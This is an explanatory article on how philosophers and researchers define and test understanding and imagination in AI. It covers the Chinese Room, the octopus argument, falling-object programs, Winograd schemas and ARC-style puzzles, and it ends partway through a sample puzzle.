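# Defining and measuring understanding and imagination in AI systems

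## What understanding and imagination mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, draw pictures, make short films and write software, but people disagree about whether any of them understands or imagines anything. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how a system performs when someone changes the question, or what goes on inside it. Much of it is about what "understanding" and "imagination" mean. Philosophers argued over both words long before there were computers, and the people who build and test AI have not agreed on their meanings either. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests AI models, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would even mean for something to understand.

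### How the systems are made

Most current systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random. Engineers put data through the network, compare the result with the one they wanted, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Stratos Idreos, a Harvard computer scientist, gives the Harvard Gazette the example of a network that receives hundreds of medical images with tumours and hundreds without. After enough corrections, it sorts new images correctly, even though nobody has written a rule for what a tumour looks like.

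A language model is trained on text. The network receives a passage and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and training adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To generate text, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, repeating the process for each new token. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more like an assistant.

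Many image generators are neural networks trained to estimate the random noise that engineers have added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and a caption and removes the noise step by step. A video generator can do the same for a sequence of frames. An agent is usually a language model in a loop with tools. The model outputs a command, a search or a mouse click, which other software carries out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Developers often train agents on tasks with checkable results and reinforce what the model did in successful attempts.

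AI systems are trained to predict the next token, predict noise or complete a task. People dispute whether systems that succeed at this training also understand or imagine.

### Understanding and "what if" questions

Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is to see how things are connected, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues report in *Machine understanding* (2026). Knowledge, by contrast, can be of a single fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining by looking outside, yet may have no idea why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding involves grasping the parts of something and how they depend on one another, so it comes in degrees and usually takes more work than knowledge.

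"Seeing" and "hanging together" are metaphors, and nobody can mark a test against a metaphor. The philosopher of science James Woodward has a more usable account. As Chen and colleagues describe his view, the metaphors amount to the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Philosophers call these questions counterfactual because they are about something that is not the case.

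Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so a person who has only the records of both can predict one from the other quite well. Those records alone suggest that a storm would follow if someone pushed the needle down with a finger. A person who understands the arrangement knows that the weather wouldn't change, because the pressure drives both the needle and the storms, while the needle affects neither the pressure nor the storms. The philosopher Stephen Grimm thinks of this kind of understanding as holding a "mobile" map, in which a person can change the value at one point and follow which other values change and which stay the same. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, car mechanics do this with engines they have never seen before.

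Not everyone thinks this makes understanding a special capacity. Emily Sullivan points out that even plain knowledge depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, I know that the traffic light is red only if I would have got the colour right had it been green. Kareem Khalifa likewise holds that the abilities involved are ordinary ones that scientists use whenever they weigh explanations. If they are right, understanding is continuous with knowledge, but counterfactual questions would still be a good way to find out how much understanding someone has.

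The feeling of having understood is a much worse guide. Henk de Regt argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and psychological research supports him that it isn't sufficient. Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. So a person's report "I understand" is weak evidence, and a chatbot's is surely no stronger, since its training text is full of people saying it.

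### The imitation game, the Chinese Room and the look-up machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) declined to answer the question "Can machines think?" as it stood. He wrote that if the meaning of "think" lies in how people commonly use the word, the question would have to be settled by a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit apart from him and are known to him only as X and Y, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

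People now call this the Turing test, usually in a simpler form in which a computer passes if people mistake it for a human in written conversation. Researchers have since run versions of it, and forecasters have bet on the outcome. Turing meant the game to turn the argument about thinking machines into a question that observation can answer. It includes no theory of what thinking is, and it tests only the machine's answers, not how the machine arrives at them.

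The philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that right answers are not enough to show understanding. He was disputing the claim, which he called strong AI, that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, the program could be asked whether he ate the hamburger and would answer no, although that detail is not in the story.

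Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. To the people outside, his answers to questions about English stories are equally good, but he understands every word of the English and none of the Chinese. Since he has everything that a computer running the program has, he concludes that running a program, whatever the program is, is not enough for understanding.

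Searle accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines that think. His Chinese room argument is aimed at programs, which he says lack the causal powers that let brains think. He allows that something built of other materials could have the same powers.

Searle expected objections and answered several in the same article. According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but he is only part of a system that does, along with the rule book, scratch paper and stores of symbols. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises all of it and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still does not know that any of the symbols stands for a hamburger. Searle adds that if having inputs, outputs and rules were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands too, since at some level of description it also processes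 information.

Critics reject the step from "he does not understand" to "nothing in him does". Jack Copeland's counterexample, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that when someone catches a cricket ball, parts of their brain solve equations that they could not solve themselves. David Cole asks what the room would answer if someone asked it, in Chinese, what it had for breakfast. The answer would not describe Searle's breakfast. Any understanding there would belong to someone other than the man who turns the pages, so his ignorance is no evidence against it. I find it hard to see how having the man memorise the rules answers this objection. The thought experiment therefore leaves open whether the room understands.

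The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle notes that this concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and they are all still squiggles to him. Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that the failure of one link does not show that every link would fail. Some version of the robot reply still appeals to many people. Cheryl Chen, a Harvard philosopher, told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not".

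The Chinese room has a rule book that somebody wrote and nobody changes, and Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that much of the story's intuitive appeal comes from this picture. A neural network's weights come from training, which gives related words related internal representations, whereas in the rule book "mountain" and "river" are just two shapes. Kim accepts that this difference weakens the intuition more than the argument. A person with enough time and paper could do a language model's arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese. Searle had already considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he concluded that it would not understand Chinese either.

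Ned Block used an imagined look-up machine to argue that behaviour alone does not settle whether something is intelligent, because it also matters how the behaviour is produced. In his thought experiment, programmers store a list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would converse sensibly for as long as the list lasted, but without thinking, since all the intelligence in its answers came from the people who wrote the list. Block was among the first to press the systems reply against Searle, and he allows that a program using a different kind of process from the look-up machine's might be intelligent.

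Nobody could build the full machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly follow at each point, a hundred-word exchange would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But partial versions are easy to build, and Chen and colleagues consider Block's case a better match than Searle's for current complaints that AI systems merely retrieve. Block's case also shows where accounts that define understanding by what a system can do differ from accounts that consider what is inside it.

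### Three kinds of imagination

Imagination is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), in its January 2026 revision, defines imagining roughly as representing something without aiming at how things actually are, at present and from one's own point of view. This covers daydreams, plans, novels and guesses about what a colleague is thinking. Kendall Walton, who wrote perhaps the most influential modern book on the subject, went through many cases and admitted that he couldn't say what they had in common. Bence Nanay would drop the word from the science of the mind and talk about mental imagery instead.

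Claims about imagination in AI conflate at least three things. One is mental imagery, which means forming and transforming picture-like content that is not present to the senses. Nanay's *Mental Imagery* gives the everyday example of closing your eyes and visualising an apple. If you then imagine turning the apple upside down, you are transforming the image. Imagery can also involve other senses, as when a tune runs through your head.

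Simulation is working out what would happen by running a world model forward. A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides what the system does. Someone about to pull the bottom plate from a stack simulates when they see that the rest will fall. Small children also simulate in play. In an experiment by Alan Leslie, children at a pretend tea party saw one cup tipped over, then treated that cup as empty and the others as still full, though all the cups were really empty.

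Creative imagination means producing ideas that are both new and suited to the task, as when a cook makes a good dinner nobody has made before from what is left in the fridge. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, in a taxonomy described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe it as combining ideas in unexpected and unconventional ways. Without the requirement that ideas suit the task, the surprising output of a random word generator would also count as creative.

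Success at one of these forms of imagination is weak evidence of success at the others. People with aphantasia report that they cannot form mental images, though it is unsettled whether they have no images or have weak or unconscious ones. Yet a person can suppose that a certain candidate wins the election and reason about the effects on the economy without picturing anything. An image generator's output does not prove that the system has imagery either, because a picture that viewers can see does not show whether anything picture-like guided its making. Nor does a mental image determine what someone imagines, since the same image can serve for a suitcase alone in a living room and for a suitcase with a cat hidden behind it.

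Simulation is the kind of imagination most closely tied to understanding, because both involve counterfactuals. To say what the weather would do if someone pushed the needle, a person has to represent a situation that is not actual and follow it through, which is imagining in the encyclopedia's sense. Robert Nozick wrote that understanding places a thing "in a network of possibility", showing how it would connect with things that are not actual. But either can occur without much of the other. A physicist can get the answer from a formula while imagining very little, and the people who misjudge the helicopter may be imagining it vividly but wrongly. Block's machine would also pass a test made of "what if" questions, because the answers can sit in its table like any others. Such questions are therefore informative only to the extent that their answers could not have been stored beforehand.

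### Whether either needs conscious experience

Earlier philosophers of understanding tended to dismiss the idea that it requires consciousness. Some recent ones are less sure, for reasons involving imagination. Chen and colleagues describe a person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The person's understanding seems to improve. They may grasp the same fact more deeply, or they may gain a different kind of understanding, possibly one that only something with experiences can have.

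By 2010, Searle was describing the Chinese Room as an argument about consciousness as well as meaning, a shift that the original argument does not directly support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Stevan Harnad thinks that even a robot whose symbols were properly connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding. But we credit toddlers and dogs with some grasp of language without first settling what their inner lives are like. And if someone was asked "what is five plus seven" and worked out the correct answer while having the experience of hearing "what is ten plus fourteen", it would be strange to say they had not understood the question.

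The dispute over imagination depends partly on which kind of imagination is meant. Amy Kind holds that all imagining involves imagery, and many philosophers treat imagery as an experience much like perceiving. But on some accounts, people work out what others think and feel through simulation that happens entirely outside awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of these accounts cite evidence from neuroscience.

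Kim proposes splitting understanding into three questions: how far a system's representations capture the structure of the world, how far it can access its own internal states, and whether it has experiences. The split is useful because only the third question may be impossible to answer with a performance test. A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. If understanding requires experience, a zombie that speaks perfect English does not understand English, and no exam could reveal this.

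## Stating exactly what a system is said to understand

Someone who says "this model understands physics" has left out most of what another person would need to check it. Physics could mean school exercises about falling balls or research on black holes. The model could be working alone, or with a calculator and an expert at the keyboard. And the listener has to guess what would count as understanding. Chen and colleagues offer a five-step procedure for filling these gaps:

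1. Name the system.
2. Name the target of understanding, meaning the thing that the system supposedly understands.
3. Choose an account of what understanding consists in.
4. Check that the evidence suits that account and is broad enough for the claim. If it isn't, narrow the claim.
5. State the claim.

### The system and the target

A claim about understanding can refer to a system at any of four levels. A base system is a general technique, such as language models as a type. A trained system is one model with its weights fixed. An embedded system is a trained model that can draw on something outside itself, such as a search engine or a person who prompts it to reason step by step. A distributed system is the whole group, such as the model and that person together, and the understanding need not belong to either alone. The same levels apply to people. We can ask whether humans understand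 language, whether the graduates of one language school understand English, whether graduates with pencil and paper understand logic, and whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

People often gather evidence at one level and make their claim at another. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, 2024) describes Bob, who is bad at explaining or recognising safe driving but has an excellent record in a car whose safety system tells him what to do. The safety system cannot drive without Bob. His record is good evidence about Bob and the system together, but poor evidence about how he would drive an ordinary van. Similarly, if a model solves geometry problems while a mathematician prompts it, some of the understanding may be the mathematician's.

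Sometimes no single part of a system is a good candidate for the thing that understands. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares language models to a jury whose members are replaced each morning, and whose new jurors have only the notes that earlier panels left. The jury may reach a sound verdict even though no juror followed the whole case. Some commercial products can raise a similar problem because they pass each question to one of several models without showing the user which one.

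Claims about base systems are the hardest to support. The claim that language models cannot understand English covers models nobody has built yet, so no number of failures by existing models would prove it.

A claim about understanding should be just as careful to specify what is understood. Understanding English syntax is different from understanding what English words mean, and understanding a programming language may have little in common with understanding a person. Zhang and colleagues point out that "Bob knows his phone number" sounds ordinary, but "Bob understands his phone number" sounds odd unless he can do something more with it, such as dial it from abroad. They also note that a language model can say what to cook with apples, but most people who understand apples could also recognize apple juice by taste. Written answers alone therefore support a narrower claim than "the model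 understands apples".

### Two programs that predict falling objects

Chen and colleagues' main example is a pair of imaginary programs that each take a number of seconds and output how far an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances for certain times and returns the matching entry. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second near the Earth's surface. For two seconds it gives ½ × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres.

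On one test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula leaves out air resistance, which slowed the real objects whose falls are recorded in LOOK-UP's table. Two imaginary scientists accept both scores but disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP does, because understanding is at least partly a matter of scoring well. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because its formula captures something about how objects fall that is at best implicit in the table.

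For Dr Decode, who has a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or processes. This account favours EQUATION over LOOK-UP, even within the range where both programs give the same answers, because EQUATION contains the relationship between time and distance, including the fact that doubling the time quadruples the distance, while LOOK-UP contains only separate pairs of numbers.

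The main difficulty for model-based accounts is specifying which internal properties count and detecting them reliably. Researchers have looked for world models inside systems trained on moves in the board game Othello and on taxi routes, but their methods work only under limited conditions. Another problem is that a system may contain representations that don't affect its behavior. If scientists found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of someone who keeps misapplying it, most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

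On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. Dr Benchmark holds a crude version, in which the ability is just the score on this one test, and so favours LOOK-UP. But an ability-based account can also favour EQUATION. Suppose the table has entries for two and three seconds but not for 2.5. LOOK-UP then has no answer for 2.5 seconds, because a stored answer helps only with the question it was stored for. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, which is close to the truth for a dense object that air hardly slows. If the ability in question is predicting falls in general, EQUATION has more of it despite its lower score.

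Zhang and colleagues work out an ability-based account in more detail. A verifier, meaning whoever judges the understanding, decides which inputs are relevant to a target. The set of input-output pairs for all those inputs then fully characterises the system's understanding of that target. The definition contains no pass mark, and its results are only as reliable as the verifier. Someone who cannot tell English from French might watch the chatbot Claude answer in French and conclude that it understands English.

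The full set of pairs is usually endless, and observers see only a small part of it. The main objection to ability-based accounts is therefore that observed successes do not determine which ability produced them. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Testing it on a feather dropped in a room would help to decide, but a similar question would then arise. Even observers who think that understanding is entirely a matter of ability may therefore want to look inside a system, because finding a formula there is a reason to expect correct answers to questions they have not asked.

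### When a score is only evidence

The two doctors also disagree about how a test score relates to understanding. For Dr Benchmark, scoring well on the test means understanding, just as crossing the line first means winning a race, so the score settles the question. Dr Decode treats a high score only as evidence of understanding, and would disregard it if something else explained it. A doctor would likewise disregard a high temperature as evidence of an infection after learning that the patient had just left a sauna.

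In practice, most people who use benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) are closer to the thermometer view than their wording suggests. A researcher who gives a model a few hundred puzzles wants to learn about its abstract reasoning, not whether it understands those particular puzzles. So even on an ability-based account, the score is only evidence of understanding, because the ability extends beyond the test items. On a model-based account, the evidence is less direct because it has to support a conclusion about what is inside the system.

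The same test score may be good evidence of understanding for one kind of test-taker but not for another. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored within the top 10% on the American bar exam. For law students, such a score is good evidence of legal understanding, because students who earn it have usually also learned to apply the law to new cases. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 had no legal experience and might not have had the general ability that the exam measures in people. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 understands the law, and anyone who relies on it has to explain why the link between score and understanding in humans should also hold for the model.

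### Requirements about history and experience

Some people think that a system with the right internals or abilities understands something only if it also acquired them in the right way. Chen and colleagues imagine an image classifier that labels a photograph "class 949". To find out what the label is about, they suggest looking at the system's history, in which the people who labelled the training pictures were referring to strawberries. They also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, by talking with her. It has never met a second patient, Alex B., who is so similar that talking with her instead would have left the system in exactly the same state. Anyone who says that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. must be relying on its history, because nothing else differs.

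An objection is that Alex B. would get equally good help at her first appointment. For someone choosing a therapist, a difference that appears in neither the system's behaviour nor its internals may not matter much. History is also not a clear reason to prefer either of the falling-object programs. If people filled LOOK-UP's table by measuring real falls, it has a direct connection with falling objects, though its contents are too narrow to credit it with understanding gravity. EQUATION's origin is unspecified, but such an accurate formula probably derives partly from measurements too.

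Understanding may also require experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner observes that when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, the mother means that the girl hasn't yet had the experiences that go with the word, not that her vocabulary is wrong. This requirement is most plausible for targets like love and grief, and it gives no ready way to choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION. The main objection is that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. People may also need to feel love only in order to form the right internal model of it, in which case the understanding would be the model itself.

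### The octopus and the ants

The argument about history has been fiercest over language. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke, such as getting a listener to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Intents are about things outside language, and the training data contain only expressions, so they argue that the system cannot learn which intents go with which expressions, however much text it sees.

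Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable between them. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A accepts the reply. Bender and Koller say that the reply has meaning only because A gives it one. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it would need to connect the words to actual sticks and bears.

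Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. Imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but on no data about what happens when they run. Bender and Koller agree that it would be unfair to ask this model to execute a program, because its training data contain nothing about what running a program does. They concede that real code often includes tests listing inputs and expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to recognise these would have some of the missing connection between code and what it does. They also exclude from their argument systems whose training goes beyond predicting text, for example by pairing sentences with photographs. Most current assistants have had additional training, so the argument does not apply to them as it stands.

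The octopus argument defines understanding as recovering intents, and predicts that a system trained on text alone will eventually give a reply that exposes its lack of understanding. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible answers to requests like that. Their additional training may explain some of the improvement, but the reasoning behind the prediction also had a weak step. Bender and Koller argued that since people always have new things to say, the octopus could keep up only by memorising infinitely many replies. An octopus that works like LOOK-UP would have to do that, but one that had found the regularities behind the conversations, as EQUATION has for falling objects, would not need to store each reply.

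Good answers don't refute the definition, since someone can always say that the octopus answered well without recovering A's intent. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott writes that people who have ruled out understanding in advance must conclude that any comprehension test a model passes is a bad test, even if they accept it for humans. He thinks that the opposite policy, of crediting understanding to whatever behaves as if it understands, also has a problem, because any choice of how many tests are enough will seem arbitrary.

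Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that models receive more than bare symbols. Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a student named Luke texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Luke's only information about Peano is one mistaken sentence he read in an article, yet his word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name traces back to the man. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean beeches when they say "beech". Language models are trained on words with histories like these, so the models' words may inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text.

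Mandelkern and Linzen say "may" because the model would have to count as part of the community, and they leave open whether it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that it doesn't. They rely on a point from Saul Kripke, who helped develop the historical view of reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. To borrow a word's reference, a speaker must intend to use the word as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that if a language model intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but they think it must be simple enough for a small child to have, and they see no clear argument that models lack it.

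Hattiangadi and Schoubye's weakest supporting reason is their claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same list of numbers whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true when the word enters the network, but later layers change the numbers according to the surrounding words, so the two meanings end up with different encodings. This removes one reason for thinking that a model cannot intend anything, though it doesn't prove that a model does.

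Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about reference, very little follows about understanding. Luke refers to Peano even though the only thing he thinks he knows about him is false. Similarly, a model could meet the historical requirement for "gravity" and still get every question about gravity wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves say they are asking whether a model's words refer, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words refer to.

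### Whether the dispute is only about words

Because there are so many accounts of understanding, people who argue about whether machines understand may just be using the word differently. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) defend a version of this view in *Do Zombies Understand?*. They imagine Z, a chatbot version of the philosophical zombie. Anyone can inspect its code and weights, and it does at least as well as humans on every language test that exists or ever will. They ask whether Z understands.

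People who say Z understands mean what Goldstein and Stanovsky call functional understanding, which a system has for a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. People who say Z does not understand mean conscious understanding, which also requires subjective experience. The two groups agree about how Z behaves. Goldstein and Stanovsky conclude that the two sides in the debate over language models define understanding differently, mainly in the role they give consciousness.

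Dr Decode would not fit into either group, because he could say that the answer depends on how Z works, not on consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z's perfect record excludes the bad ways of working. A finite look-up table would eventually lack an entry for some question, and a system relying on accidental patterns would fail where the patterns were missing. This is a fair answer about Z, but it depends on Z passing every possible test. Real systems have passed a limited number, and with a limited number of tests LOOK-UP beat EQUATION. So people can agree on the definition of understanding and still disagree about whether a real system has it.

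The online essay *Whether LLMs "understand" anything is mostly a terminological dispute* also gives reason to think the dispute is not purely verbal. It argues that people conflate several claims about a model: that it contains a representation of the thing in question, that it can reason generally enough to model many unrelated things, that it distinguishes its own picture of the world from the world itself, and that it can reason slowly and explicitly. According to the essay, evidence could in principle decide such questions. Separating the meanings therefore leaves several factual disagreements that people can investigate one at a time.

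Some people consider the debate idle as long as the outputs are good. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* calls them "indifferentists" and says the attitude is practised more often than it is defended in print. But people have only seen past outputs, and a hospital deciding whether to let an AI psychiatrist prescribe drugs for anxiety needs to know how the system will treat new patients. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in which one scientist has found features of anxiety represented inside a system, while others cite its test results, its training history or its lack of feelings. The scientists could all have their facts right and still argue indefinitely if none of them said which account of understanding they were using.

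Calling the disagreement verbal is therefore correct for Z but only partly correct for existing systems. The choice of definition can depend on the purpose. Chen and colleagues suggest that ability matters most for a tool, internal structure for a system that scientists study to learn from it, and perhaps history and experience for a companion.

### "This model understands physics", rewritten

The five steps can turn the vague claim into one a test could refute. The system might be one named release of a language model, with no calculator or search and one attempt per question. These conditions are part of the harness, the software around a model during a test, and changing them changes which system is being tested. "Physics" is too broad for one test, so the target might be how far compact objects fall from rest when air resistance is negligible. Suppose the account is ability-based and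 the ability includes answering "what if" questions, such as how far the same object would have fallen on the Moon.

The evidence then has to suit that choice. Textbook exercises about a ball dropped for two seconds would be poor evidence, because the training text probably contains the answers. Better questions would be newly written, with unusual times and with different values of gravity, and some would include details that make no difference, such as the colour of the object. The claim could then read:

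*This release, without tools and with one attempt per question, will give the distance to within 2% on at least 95 of 100 new problems about compact objects falling from rest with negligible air resistance, 30 of them set on other planets or moons.*

The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, as Trott warned, but anyone can see them and argue for others, as long as they do so before the test. A pass would support a claim about this ability in this release, but not claims about feathers, videos of falling objects or the next release. Someone with a model-based account would have to write a different claim, for instance that the model contains a representation of elapsed time and that changing it changes the model's answers as the formula predicts.

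Both programs from Chen and colleagues would fail the test, even if someone turned the questions into numbers for them. LOOK-UP has no entries for the unusual times. EQUATION would do well on the 70 problems set on Earth, but it accepts only a time as input and always uses Earth's value of g, so its answers for the Moon would be about six times too large.

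## Choosing questions and puzzles that call for understanding

Suppose a test asks a language model what "it" refers to in "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." The model may pick the racecar only because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text, so a right answer is weak evidence that it understood the sentence. Test writers therefore look for questions that can't be answered from clues like this. Some write questions in pairs, so that a misleading clue gives the wrong answer to one of the two. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which AI systems beat years ago, used this method. Others, including the makers of the ARC-AGI tests, invent puzzles with rules the system has never seen.

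### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, which is hard to judge. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences in his 1972 doctoral thesis. The best-known pair is Levesque's own:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

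The trophy is what's too large, but the suitcase is what's too small. Readers know that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small, so changing only "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, or the noun that people write about more often, will pick the same noun both times and get one sentence wrong.

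Levesque's rules forbid pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away by itself. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the example "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", which is too easy because pills can't be pregnant. The racecar sentence breaks the rules too. Both versions of a sentence must also sound natural, which makes good pairs hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the early pairs, wrote about three an hour, and a widely used version of the test has only 273 sentences.

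Trichelair and colleagues, whose work Kocijan and colleagues describe, found that the 273 sentences still included 37 that a program could solve from word associations. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs but rarely about repairing trees.

### What guessing scores

Each question has two possible answers, so a program that guesses at random gets 50% on average. With 273 independent guesses, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 273), or about 3 percentage points. Roughly 95% of random guessers score within two standard deviations of the average, or between about 44% and 56%. Someone who tries several programs and reports only the best needs a wider margin to rule out luck. Trichelair and colleagues calculated that the best of ten random guessers has more than a one-in-three chance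 of scoring above 55%.

A stricter rule gives credit only when a program gets both sentences of a pair right. A random guesser then averages ½ × ½, or 25%. A program that always picks the first noun gets 0%, although it gets 50% when each sentence counts separately. A program that gets 75% of the sentences right gets only 50% of the pairs right if each mistake falls in a different pair.

### How the challenge fell

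The only contest, held in 2016, drew six entries. The best got 58% on 60 preliminary pronoun questions, most of them from books and other published text. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences by giving the language model BERT extra training on pronoun problems. By November another team had reached 90.1%. People had scored 92.1% on 143 of the same sentences.

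Sakaguchi and colleagues, the team that reached 90.1%, had been building a harder test, *WinoGrande* (2019). They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. They then repeatedly trained simple classifiers on parts of the collection and removed sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, because those probably contained patterns that gave away the answer. This left about 12,300 sentences. People got 94% on WinoGrande and the team's model got 79.1%, as *WinoWhat* (2025) reports. The model reached 90.1% on the original challenge through extra training on the WinoGrande sentences.

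The filtering often removed one sentence of a pair and kept its twin. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions had no twin, so systems could again use clues outside the changed word. Other sentences broke the rule about word association. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the test-taker must say which of them had terrible nerves. By 2021 a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2%.

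Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped create the original challenge, concluded that it was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that because people use their knowledge of objects and motives to work out what a pronoun refers to, a program would have to do the same. Yet models that picked the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for it. Elazar and colleagues also found that scores fell significantly when they tightened the scoring and corrected for leftover clues and for answers that models could have absorbed from training text.

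These results are better evidence about the test than about AI in general. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and many people would also struggle to explain how they work out a pronoun. But a score of 90% only supports the claim that a system can resolve pronouns in short sentences like these. Common sense covers far more, such as planning how to load a van, and nobody had shown that a system with the first ability would have the others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence. Winograd schemas are still part of a forecasting question about "weakly general" AI on the website Metaculus.

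### A puzzle with an unfamiliar rule

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how well it performs a particular task. Suppose two people with the same background reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after five rounds and the other after 500. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. A test of this has to use tasks the system has not practised, because developers can get a system to score highly on a familiar task by training it on enough examples.

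Chollet published such a test along with the definition. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words and need only basic ideas, such as what an object is and simple geometry.

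Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, simpler than most. Letters stand for colours (blue, red, green and yellow) and dots for empty cells.

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
B B . .     B B . .     B . . .     . . . .     G . . Y
B . . R  →  B . . .     . . R R  →  . . R R     G . Y Y  →  ?
. . . R     . . . .     . . R R     . . R R     . . . Y
```

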